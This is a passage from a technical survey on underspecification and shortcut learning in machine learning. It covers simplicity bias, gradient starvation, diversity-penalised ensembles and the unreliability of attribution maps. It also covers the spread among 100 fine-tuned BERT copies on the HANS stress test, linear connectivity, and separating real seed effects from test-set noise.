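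Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, combine near-optimal models instead of choosing one. They train many decision trees on random subsets of the features, keep the near-optimal ones, group them by which features drive their predictions, and build an ensemble from one tree per group. They treat disagreement within the ensemble as a warning that new data differ from the training data. On nine public datasets, they scored each method by how often it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. The ensemble clearly beat the best competing method on one dataset (0.911 against 0.888), was within 0.005 of it on five, and was behind on three. On two of those three, fewer than 0.5% of the sampled trees were near-optimal, which left little variety to combine. The warning can fail if all the trees rely on the same spurious feature.

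### Swapped features, counterfactual changes and the cheapest separating test

Swapping a feature's values between people can create people who could not exist. A 19-year-old may receive the record of a 50-year-old with twenty convictions, and the model's error on that combination counts towards its measured reliance on the feature. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that swaps values only between people who match on the other features. In the invented example, swapping records only within each age group lowers the record rule's reliance from 1.47 to 1.31. However, exact matches become rare when there are many features.

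A swap also leaves out the downstream effects of race. If a defendant had been of another race, the police might have stopped them less often and their record might be shorter. Swapping the entry for race doesn't change the record, so a model that uses only the record has a reliance of 1.00 on race. Its prediction could still differ in the counterfactual case, which would violate counterfactual fairness.

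Even without downstream effects, a model with a reliance of 1.00 on a feature may still use that feature, because reliance measures the change in loss rather than the change in predictions. Suppose a feature is noise, unrelated to the outcome and to every other feature. Swapping its values between cases leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so every model has a reliance of exactly 1 on it, including a model whose predictions all depend on it. A contrastive test would reveal that dependence.

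A contrastive test requires choosing what to change, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* treats this as a search for the smallest change that makes two models' outputs differ. In its main experiment, each image holds three handwritten digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the label records whether the selected digit is 5 or more. The ink is close to red for large digits and close to green for small ones. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on held-out images. After edits to a single digit, their predictions differed from the correct shape-based label 26% of the time, because they had learned to use the ink color.

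To find out which features a particular network uses, the procedure starts with every candidate explanation of how it uses shape and ink that fits the observed images. It picks the edit that takes the least effort among those on which the candidates disagree, records the network's output, and discards the candidates that predicted a different one. It stops when no edit within a set limit on effort separates the remaining candidates. This took 13.6 edits per image on average and about an eighth of the effort that random edits required. However, the general search problem is NP-complete, so the search can become very slow as the number of variables grows.

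Like the COMPAS analysis, the procedure depends on an assumption about what the candidates include. If none of them describes the network correctly, they can all give the same wrong answer. In three of the experiment's networks, a component that every candidate relied on had no effect. When the procedure could manipulate that component directly, 97% of runs at the higher cost limit ended with a false guarantee. Twenty tests chosen at random, rather than based on where the candidates disagreed, exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

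## Composite images with two sufficient features, and which one a network learns

The networks that learned the ink color in the three-digit images could instead have used the shapes of the digits, which determined the label. Researchers study why training favors one feature over another by building images from two parts that each predict the label, then scrambling one part at a time.

### A digit joined to a photograph

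Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, placed handwritten digits above small color photographs. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these composites. A network could predict the label from the digit, the vehicle, or both.

To find out which feature each network had learned, Shah and colleagues randomised one half of each test image, so that it carried no information about the label, and left the other half unchanged. They then used the AUC to measure how well each network's scores separated the two classes. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

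| Network | Both halves intact | Photograph randomised | Digit randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result. The photographs were also learnable, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use. That is slightly below the accuracy the digit allows, so a network that ignored the digit would have lost some accuracy, but a network could have used both halves without losing any.

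Shah and colleagues call this tendency simplicity bias. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. One straight line is nearly enough to separate zeros from ones, but separating cars from trucks takes a much more complicated boundary.

Artificial data removed the difference in accuracy between the features. Each input was a list of numbers. One number separated the two classes with a single threshold, while in each of the others the classes alternated in five bands. Any one number was enough for 100% accuracy, and networks reached 100% from the banded numbers when the simple one was missing. When the simple number was present, the networks used only that number, even with 249 banded numbers available.

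### How the easier feature uses up the gradient

The usual explanation is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) applies the term to any feature that a network learns faster than the others.

Under cross-entropy, each training example changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label. At the start p is about 0.5, so the weights for every useful feature change substantially. The weights that process the digit grow quickly, and p soon approaches 1. Because the same factor of 1 − p scales the updates for both halves of the image, the weights that process the photograph also stop changing, before the network has learned much from it.

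A small calculation shows how lopsided the result can be. Let the model's score for the true label be m = au + bv, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The weights u and v start at zero, and the digit sends a signal of strength a = 1 while the photograph sends one of strength b = 0.1. Gradient descent then gives

du/dt = a(1 − p)

dv/dt = b(1 − p).

The growth rates of both weights share the factor 1 − p, so the weights grow in the ratio a to b, and their contributions to the score grow in the ratio a² to b², or 100 to 1. When p reaches 0.99, the score is about 4.6, and the photograph adds only 0.05 to it. That contribution alone would give the true label a probability of 51%. Training for 100 times as long would raise this to 52%. Without the digit, the photograph would have reached 99% in that longer time.

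Longer training also fails to make real networks use the feature they neglect. In an example from *Gradient Starvation*, shifting the training points slightly let a network separate two classes along one axis, and it stopped using the other. More training, several forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not make it use that axis again. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the digit-and-photograph images to ten classes. Accuracy on images where the digit no longer matched the photograph did not improve late in training, although the same training recipe reached about 90% on the photographs alone.

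Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Each input consisted of one simple feature, one banded feature and many columns of noise. After training, the weights on the simple feature were roughly √d times as large as those on the banded feature, where d is the total number of columns. The weights on the banded feature had barely changed from their random starting values.

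### Predictive features and available ones

A network can rely on a feature that is easier to learn even when another feature is more accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number in their artificial data so that it allowed only 95% accuracy, and left the banded numbers perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the noisy number and scored about 95% on test data, even when the training settings were chosen from 180 combinations for the best validation score. The same kind of network reached 100% when trained without the noisy number.

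*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found a similar trade-off with a different kind of difficulty. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two values is true. Networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

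They also found that they could predict which feature would dominate by examining a network before training. Using images of colored, textured shapes, they trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the untrained network's internal activity. Color was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on data where two of these features each predicted the label perfectly, the one that had been easier to read before training dominated. The other feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training, even though it was also a perfect predictor.

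Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built inputs from a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more reliable but had a larger amplitude. They scored each network's reliance on the shortcut from −1 (uses only the core feature) to +1 (uses only the shortcut) and compared it with the score of the statistically optimal classifier. One network trained with a less predictive but more available shortcut scored 0.53 higher than the optimal classifier.

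The excess grew with network depth, and linear networks showed little of it. The result for linear networks is compatible with the lopsided weights in the linear calculation above, because both features in that calculation matched the label perfectly and many weightings fitted the data. When the features are noisy, a linear model has only one best weighting.

Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for wide two-layer networks with ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's amplitude and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. The network therefore favors the less reliable feature once its amplitude is about 1.24 times as large.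 The rule predicts which feature the network favors but gives little indication of how strong that preference is in practice. The experiments on depth used an amplitude ratio of 64.

In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a colored circle and a colored square, and a ResNet18 network was biased towards the larger object even when its color was less predictive. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird or removing patches of the background made networks rely more on the bird. This fits the cow example, since grass usually fills more of a photograph than the cow does.

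Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained networks and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label. Its measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another.

### When every seed makes the same choice

Agreement between networks trained with different seeds is weak reassurance if they all start with the same bias. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, made collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Each block predicted the label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network used only the digit, and none did better than chance when the digit was random.

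Shah and colleagues trained networks with different seeds on a dataset whose features were all equally complicated, and the networks learned different features. Each network was about 75% accurate, and averaging the outputs of five or ten improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. A second dataset contained one simple but noisy feature, which every network learned. These networks were also about 75% accurate, but they made their mistakes on the same examples, so averaging ten of them left accuracy at 75%. Random starting weights can therefore determine which feature a network learns when the features are equally easy to learn, but not when one is much easier. The reward models in an ensemble, which score language models' answers, can share errors in the same way.

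This complicates the use of reseeding to diagnose a structural failure. A failure that appears with every seed normally suggests that the spurious feature improves validation performance, but it can also occur because ordinary training misses a good alternative. In the artificial data with the noisy feature, every network relied on that feature even though doing so lowered accuracy by five points. Training a network on data in which the suspect feature is random can separate the two explanations. If the network then does as well as before, a good alternative exists and ordinary training was missing it.

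### Training models to differ

Teney and colleagues looked for the neglected solutions by training many classifiers together and penalising them for relying on the same features. Their objective is to minimise

Σᵢ R(gᵢ∘f) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ)·∇gⱼ(hₖ).

Here f is an optional network that all the classifiers share, hₖ = f(xₖ) is its output for training example k, and gᵢ is classifier i. R is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇gᵢ(hₖ) measures how classifier i's top score changes with a small change in each part of hₖ, so it indicates which parts the classifier depends on.

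Suppose hₖ consists of two features, A and B. If two classifiers both depend only on A, each has gradient (1, 0), and the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one depends only on A and the other only on B, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dot product is 0. The training loss keeps their predictions similar on the training examples, while the penalty makes them diverge as inputs move away from those examples.

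Teney and colleagues tested each classifier on four sets of collages, each set with only one informative block. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier on each set, where chance is 50%.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only this block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Best of 32 ordinary networks | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
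| Best of 32 trained to differ | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |

The penalty recovered classifiers for all four blocks, and each typically did well on only one. This shows that training can find features it would otherwise ignore. But the classifiers are not all equally good by the usual standard of accuracy on ordinary held-out collages. This architecture reaches only 68.7% accuracy from photographs, so a classifier that used only the photograph could not match the digit classifier, and a near-optimal set with a small tolerance would exclude it.

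Gains on more realistic images were smaller. One dataset shows people doing six activities in surroundings that differ between training and testing, such as climbers on rock in training and on ice in testing. The best of 64 classifiers improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, but training with an existing penalty on large outputs reached 67.0%. A test across collections was more persuasive. Teney and colleagues picked the classifier that did best on paintings, then had it detect horses and people in a separate set of photographs. It scored 79.7 out of 100, against 74.6 for the best of 64 ordinary networks picked the same way.

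### Choosing between the models, or keeping several

All these "best" figures depend on someone being able to identify the best model, which takes information beyond ordinary validation data. Teney and colleagues list several sources of that information: a small labeled sample from the new setting, contrastive tests, and an expert's judgement about which part of the image should matter.

If one classifier relies on the digit and another on the photograph, a few extra labeled collages in which the digit and photograph indicate different classes would usually be enough to tell which classifier to keep. Whoever labels them must first decide what the task is. Training diverse models first lets that decision wait until after training, and choosing between the models takes far fewer labels than the training set contains.

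Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, avoid choosing. They start from one trained network and adapt it to unlabeled test images. Existing methods do this by minimising entropy, which makes the network's predictions more confident. But confidence doesn't determine accuracy. On images with a zoom blur, five runs of one such method ended with nearly identical entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracies from 32.9% to 45.1%.

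Shamsi and colleagues therefore make K copies of the network's normalisation parameters, which rescale its internal signals, and minimise

(1/K) Σᵢ ℓ(X; θᵢ) + λΩ(θ₁, …, θ_K).

X is the batch of test images, θᵢ is copy i, ℓ is the entropy loss, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the copies different. One version of Ω penalises aligned gradients, much as Teney and colleagues do, and another rewards different predictions. The method then averages the copies' predictions.

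With a vision transformer and one test image at a time, the single adapted network averaged 60.6% accuracy across 15 kinds of image corruption. Several copies without a penalty averaged 62.2%, and the version that rewards different predictions averaged 63.4%. More than half of the gain therefore came from having several copies.

Averaging cannot help when all the copies fail together. In a test with unevenly distributed classes, a ResNet-50 classified 33.6% of foggy images correctly before adaptation and about 1% after ordinary adaptation. Three versions with several copies classified between 1.4% and 4.3% correctly. The method also freezes all the other weights, so it can mostly just reweight what the original network already computes, and it probably cannot use features the network did not learn in training.

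### What attribution maps respond to

An attribution map, which scores each pixel's importance to the prediction, seems to offer an easier way to see which feature a model uses. A bright patch over the digit would suggest that the network uses the digit. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such patches do show which feature a network uses.

In one experiment, networks were trained to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. In the third, the training pictures had no watermark. The networks trained with the informative watermark did use it, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where it was no longer informative.

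The maps barely reflected this difference. Five common attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

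The maps gave the watermark even more importance for networks trained without watermarks, and a simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to any network, produced similar maps. This counts against the objection that the maps are right to highlight a useless watermark because a network might need to process it in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. Reversing the numerical code for brightness also reduced the watermark's importance under three of the methods in most conditions, although the pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially the same. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps respond mainly to salience, or how strongly a region stands out. They tested one standard type of convolutional network with the methods' default settings, so other combinations of network and settings might do better.

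Hermann and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they compared a network trained on pictures with small birds to one trained on pictures with large birds. On the same test pictures, the maps for the first network highlighted the background and those for the second highlighted the bird, which matched how the networks behaved. Salience cannot explain this difference, because both networks were given the same pictures. However, Hermann and colleagues showed the match between maps and behaviour with example pictures, and they already knew from behavioural tests which feature each network used.

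A bright region on a single map is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on that region. Comparing different models' maps of the same picture removes the effect of salience, but the remaining difference may be small, as it was for the watermark. Teney and colleagues suggest inspecting gradient maps as one way to choose among their classifiers. The watermark results are a reason to check that choice by randomising the highlighted region and seeing whether the predictions change.

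## One hundred language models fine-tuned on the same sentence-inference data

A shortcut can also arise in ordinary language data, where no experimenter planted it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same sentence pairs. Fine-tuning means training a model on a specific task after it has already learned from a large body of text. The copies scored almost the same on held-out pairs, but on one simple kind of question their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

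### A rule that is usually right

The task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction, and neutral. The training data, MNLI, consist of 392,702 sentence pairs that crowd workers helped to write. For example, the premise "You outwitted me" is paired with the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me", which contradicts it.

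A model can label many such pairs correctly by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same sentence.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage the rule. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could treat those pairs as an exception and keep the rule. If contradicting pairs are equally rare in MNLI's development set, which serves as held-out data, only six or seven of its 9,815 pairs would contradict the rule. Getting all of them right instead of wrong would raise validation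 accuracy by about 0.07 percentage points.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen therefore built a stress test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which targets this rule and two narrower versions of it.

| Shortcut | The model assumes entailment if | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | the premise contains all the hypothesis's words | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" |
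| Subsequence | those words are consecutive in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | they form a complete phrase or clause of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

For each shortcut, HANS has 5,000 sentence pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one, all generated from templates. The vocabulary is chosen so that a model cannot answer by judging which event is more plausible. For example, doctors are as likely to visit lawyers as lawyers are to visit doctors. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and they did about equally well on entailment and non-entailment pairs, so the shortcuts probably did not cause their mistakes.

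### What the hundred copies did

Every copy started from the same pretrained BERT weights, with a new linear classifier to turn BERT's output into one of the three labels. Fine-tuning adjusted all the weights over three passes through MNLI. The copies differed only in the classifier's random initial weights and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set. On average, two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs, although two models that are each wrong on 16% of the pairs could agree on as few as 68%. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 are probably mislabeled.

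On HANS, every model did well when the shortcuts gave the right answer. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the shortcuts fail and the right answer is "non-entailment".

| Pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All word-overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| – passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
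| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

The doctor and lawyer example is a subject-object swap. A model that relies on word overlap answers "entailment", because "lawyer", "visited" and "doctor" all appear in the premise, while a model that uses syntax to work out who visited whom answers "non-entailment". The single BERT model in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* scored 0% on these swaps, but models fine-tuned with other seeds got up to two thirds of them right, so the 0% score does not show that BERT cannot learn the distinction from MNLI.

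### Separating the shared bias from the effect of the seed

The means in the table reflect a bias towards the shortcut that nearly every copy shares. The standard deviations reflect the effect of the seed, which changed the strength of that bias a great deal. On the word-overlap pairs, the mean of 28% is 22 points below what guessing would score. That gap is 1.8 standard deviations, so the great majority of copies did worse than guessing, and even the best one barely beat it.

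Test-set noise explains almost none of that variation. With 5,000 pairs and an accuracy of 28%, the standard error is about 0.6 points, while the standard deviation across the models is 12 points.

The better copies were distinguishing these pairs from the word-overlap pairs where "entailment" is right, not just answering "non-entailment" more often. A model that answered "non-entailment" at random 55% of the time would score 55% on these pairs but only 45% on the "entailment" pairs, where every copy scored at least 93%.

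How much bias and chance each contribute depends on the construction. For swaps, the standard deviation of accuracy is almost as large as the mean, while for passives nearly every copy failed nearly every time. The small spread for passives is weaker evidence that the copies are similar than it seems, because accuracies close to zero have little room to vary.

High validation accuracy doesn't seem to require the shared bias, even though the bias resembles a structural failure. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without them. So BERT can avoid the shortcuts without losing accuracy on MNLI, but ordinary fine-tuning misses that solution, much as the networks of Shah and colleagues missed the more accurate of two features. Part of the improvement may come from learning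 the templates. When McCoy and colleagues withheld some types of pair from training, BERT handled several of them well but scored 0% on passives whose correct label was "entailment".

Removing the association between overlap and label helps less. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, dropped MNLI pairs until the three labels were equally common at every level of word overlap. Over five seeds, BERT's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 48.8% on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on the other HANS pairs. The models had mostly become less likely to answer "entailment". MNLI accuracy also fell by three points, perhaps because the balanced set was 40% smaller.

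Such models can probably vary more than these hundred did, because all hundred started from the same pretrained weights. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that models agree even less when the pretraining seed also changes, especially on tests like HANS.

### Whether a straight line connects two models

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that the loss has many local minima, settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that the seed determines which one a copy reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated this with the same 100 models by averaging the weights of two models in varying proportions. If θ_A and θ_B are the two lists of weights, the models on the straight line between them are

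θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1.

The height of the barrier between them is the most by which the loss L on this line exceeds the same weighted average of the two models' own losses:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss is (w² − 1)². The models with w = 1 and w = −1 both have a loss of 0. Halfway between them, w is 0 and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1 high. Two models in the same valley would have little or no barrier between them.

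Juneja and colleagues measured the MNLI loss at steps of 0.1 along each of these lines. They found barriers between the five models that did best on the word-overlap pairs and the five that did worst, but the models within each group of five were well connected. Without using HANS, they then grouped all 100 models by the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models, which produced groups of 88 and 12.

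| | 88 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy on MNLI | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Mean accuracy on word-overlap pairs that defeat the shortcut | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation of the latter | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

The 12 models behave as if they mostly ignored word order. The other 88 are more sensitive to syntax but still unreliable, and they tend to do worse than the 12 on the constituent pairs. The 88 are more likely to infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran", apparently because they identify it as a complete clause.

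Based on the figures in the table, the difference between the two groups' means accounts for only about 30% of the variance in word-overlap accuracy across seeds. Almost all the rest is within the group of 88, where no large barrier separates the better models from the worse ones.

Validation accuracy does give some information about the groups. None of the 12 scored above about 84.2% on MNLI, so a developer who picked the highest-scoring copy would have avoided them, but would not have known how well that copy did among the 88. The half-point difference between the groups amounts to about 50 development pairs, far more than the six or seven that directly contradict the shortcut, so sensitivity to syntax probably helps on other pairs too. However, Juneja and colleagues used the same development set to form the groups and to score them, which makes the relationship between accuracy and group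 less certain.

A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function with their internal units in a different order. Juneja and colleagues tried to match the units of different copies and found that they were already aligned, although their method could have missed some reorderings. Curved paths do connect the groups with almost no rise in MNLI loss. Models along those paths did badly on the word-overlap pairs, which suggests that the region of low loss contains many more shortcut models than the 12 that training produced.

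Separate groups do not always behave very differently. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to recognise questions with the same meaning, and the copies again formed two groups. The groups averaged 43.6 and 42.4 out of 100 on a stress test with scrambled word order, a gap not much larger than on ordinary validation data (87.9 against 87.2).

### Joining the layers of different models

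Barriers show that two sets of weights are incompatible, but not where in the network they differ. BERT processes a sentence pair through 12 layers in sequence. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) attached the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. They used the ten copies with the best word-overlap scores and the ten with the worst.

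Joining two copies at the early or middle layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever copies were used. When more than three quarters of the layers came from the copy supplying the lower layers, joining a good copy to a bad one reduced accuracy considerably, but joining two copies from the same group of ten still barely reduced it. A statistical comparison of the layers' outputs also showed that the difference was in the last layers. The copies therefore seem to process sentences similarly until late in the network and then use the results differently.

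Successful joins are weaker evidence than failed ones. Many such experiments insert a small trained layer to translate between the two networks, and Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that this layer can hide large differences. They joined a network that recognized digits by background color to one that recognized them by shape, and the combination was at least as accurate as the shape network alone. Clusters of random noise worked too, since the translating layer only had to match ten clusters to ten digits. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to the method not accounting for which input changes each network ignores. Brown and colleagues could join their models without a translating layer because all the copies had started from the same BERT weights. Nothing in the combined models could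 therefore have learned to hide a mismatch.

Even models that fail HANS may contain the information needed to pass it. Delbari and Pilehvar used HANS labels to train a new linear classifier on the final hidden representations of fine-tuned BERT models, and it separated the two answers with 95.6% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy was only about 56%, so the classifier was not just fitting noise. It could still have learned to recognise HANS's templates, which would not require understanding the sentences.

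### Newer and larger models

BERT is old and very small by current standards. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) fine-tuned it again with ten seeds and found the same bias. The new copies averaged 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS as a whole, compared with 57% on HANS for the original copies. GPT-4o, a much larger model that the paper tested by prompting without fine-tuning, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. It clearly relies less on the shortcuts, but we can't tell from one model how much its behaviour would change with another training seed.

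Longer pretraining seems to reduce both the reliance on shortcuts and the variation between runs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. In Delbari and Pilehvar's five runs, RoBERTa averaged 50.1% on the pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. BERT averaged 32.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among fine-tuned RoBERTa models.

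Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) report the closest test on larger models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights on only 128 examples, three times each. When the examples came from MNLI, validation accuracy varied by several points between most runs, so differences on HANS are hard to interpret. Runs on SNLI, an older inference dataset, allow a better comparison. OPT-30B averaged 96.1% on held-out SNLI pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 58.8% on HANS, with a standard deviation of 5.6. For OLMo2-32B, the standard deviations were 0.1 points on SNLI and 2.7 on HANS. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and 128 examples constrain a model far less than MNLI's 392,702, so these figures do not show how much large models would vary after fine-tuning on a full dataset.

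## Image classifiers retrained many times, and how to separate real differences from test-set noise

The spread among the hundred BERT copies on word-overlap pairs was far too wide to be due to chance. Retrained image classifiers often differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, so telling a real difference from chance requires a calculation.

### Fifty networks on corrupted photographs

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes a retraining study on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the validation photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights, varying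 the seed and how they initialised the new weights. Those runs averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

Both groups were then tested on two shifted datasets. ImageNet-C consists of the validation photographs with artificial damage such as pixelation or snow, and the figures below are for the most severe level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions, and it shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

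| Test images | ResNet-50 mean | Standard deviation | BiT mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Most of the accuracy loss is common to all the copies. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, while the choice of seed typically changes it by 2.4 points, which is still more than 20 times the spread on clean images. BiT is more accurate on every test, but its runs also differ, and on the contrast test they vary more than the ResNet-50 runs do.

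Across the copies, clean accuracy correlated only weakly with accuracy on corrupted images, and all the 95% confidence intervals included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation with clean accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (0.13 to 0.71).

A spread of 0.2 points on ObjectNet could easily be luck, so D'Amour and colleagues ran a permutation test. It compares the observed spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors were distributed at random among the copies. On ObjectNet, random errors would produce a spread as large as the observed one about twice in 1,000 tries for ResNet-50, and even less often for BiT. On clean ImageNet photographs, they would do so 20% of the time for ResNet-50 and 47% for BiT. So the copies really differ on ObjectNet, while their differences on clean images look like chance.

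Pairs of copies also disagree more on ObjectNet. Two ResNet-50s give different labels to 51% of its photographs, compared with 25% of clean photographs from the same classes. This is weaker evidence, because networks that are wrong three quarters of the time can disagree just by giving different wrong labels.

### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

The main statistical objection to retraining studies is that a network trained from one random seed may score well only because the test set happens to contain few of the images it gets wrong. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, examined this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, with a standard deviation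 of 0.15 points, and the best beat the worst by 1.4 points. The two leading methods on CIFAR-10 have usually been less than one point apart, so a researcher could mistake a good seed for a better method.

Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. A network that was better because of its seed should have done well on both. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Among networks trained for only four passes, though, those that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

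### Subtracting the noise

The fully trained networks make errors that are nearly independent from one test image to another. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. If some networks were better overall, they would be right more often on many images at once, so the results would be correlated.

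Jordan uses this to estimate the true spread, meaning the spread in accuracy that would remain on an unlimited test set from the same source. Let eᵢ(h) be 1 if run h gets test image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let err(h) be the run's error rate over all n images. The estimate of the true variance is

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [Var(err(h)) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ(h))],

where both variances are taken over runs. The first term in the brackets is the variance that the test set shows. The second is the variance that would appear if every image were a separate coin toss with its own odds.

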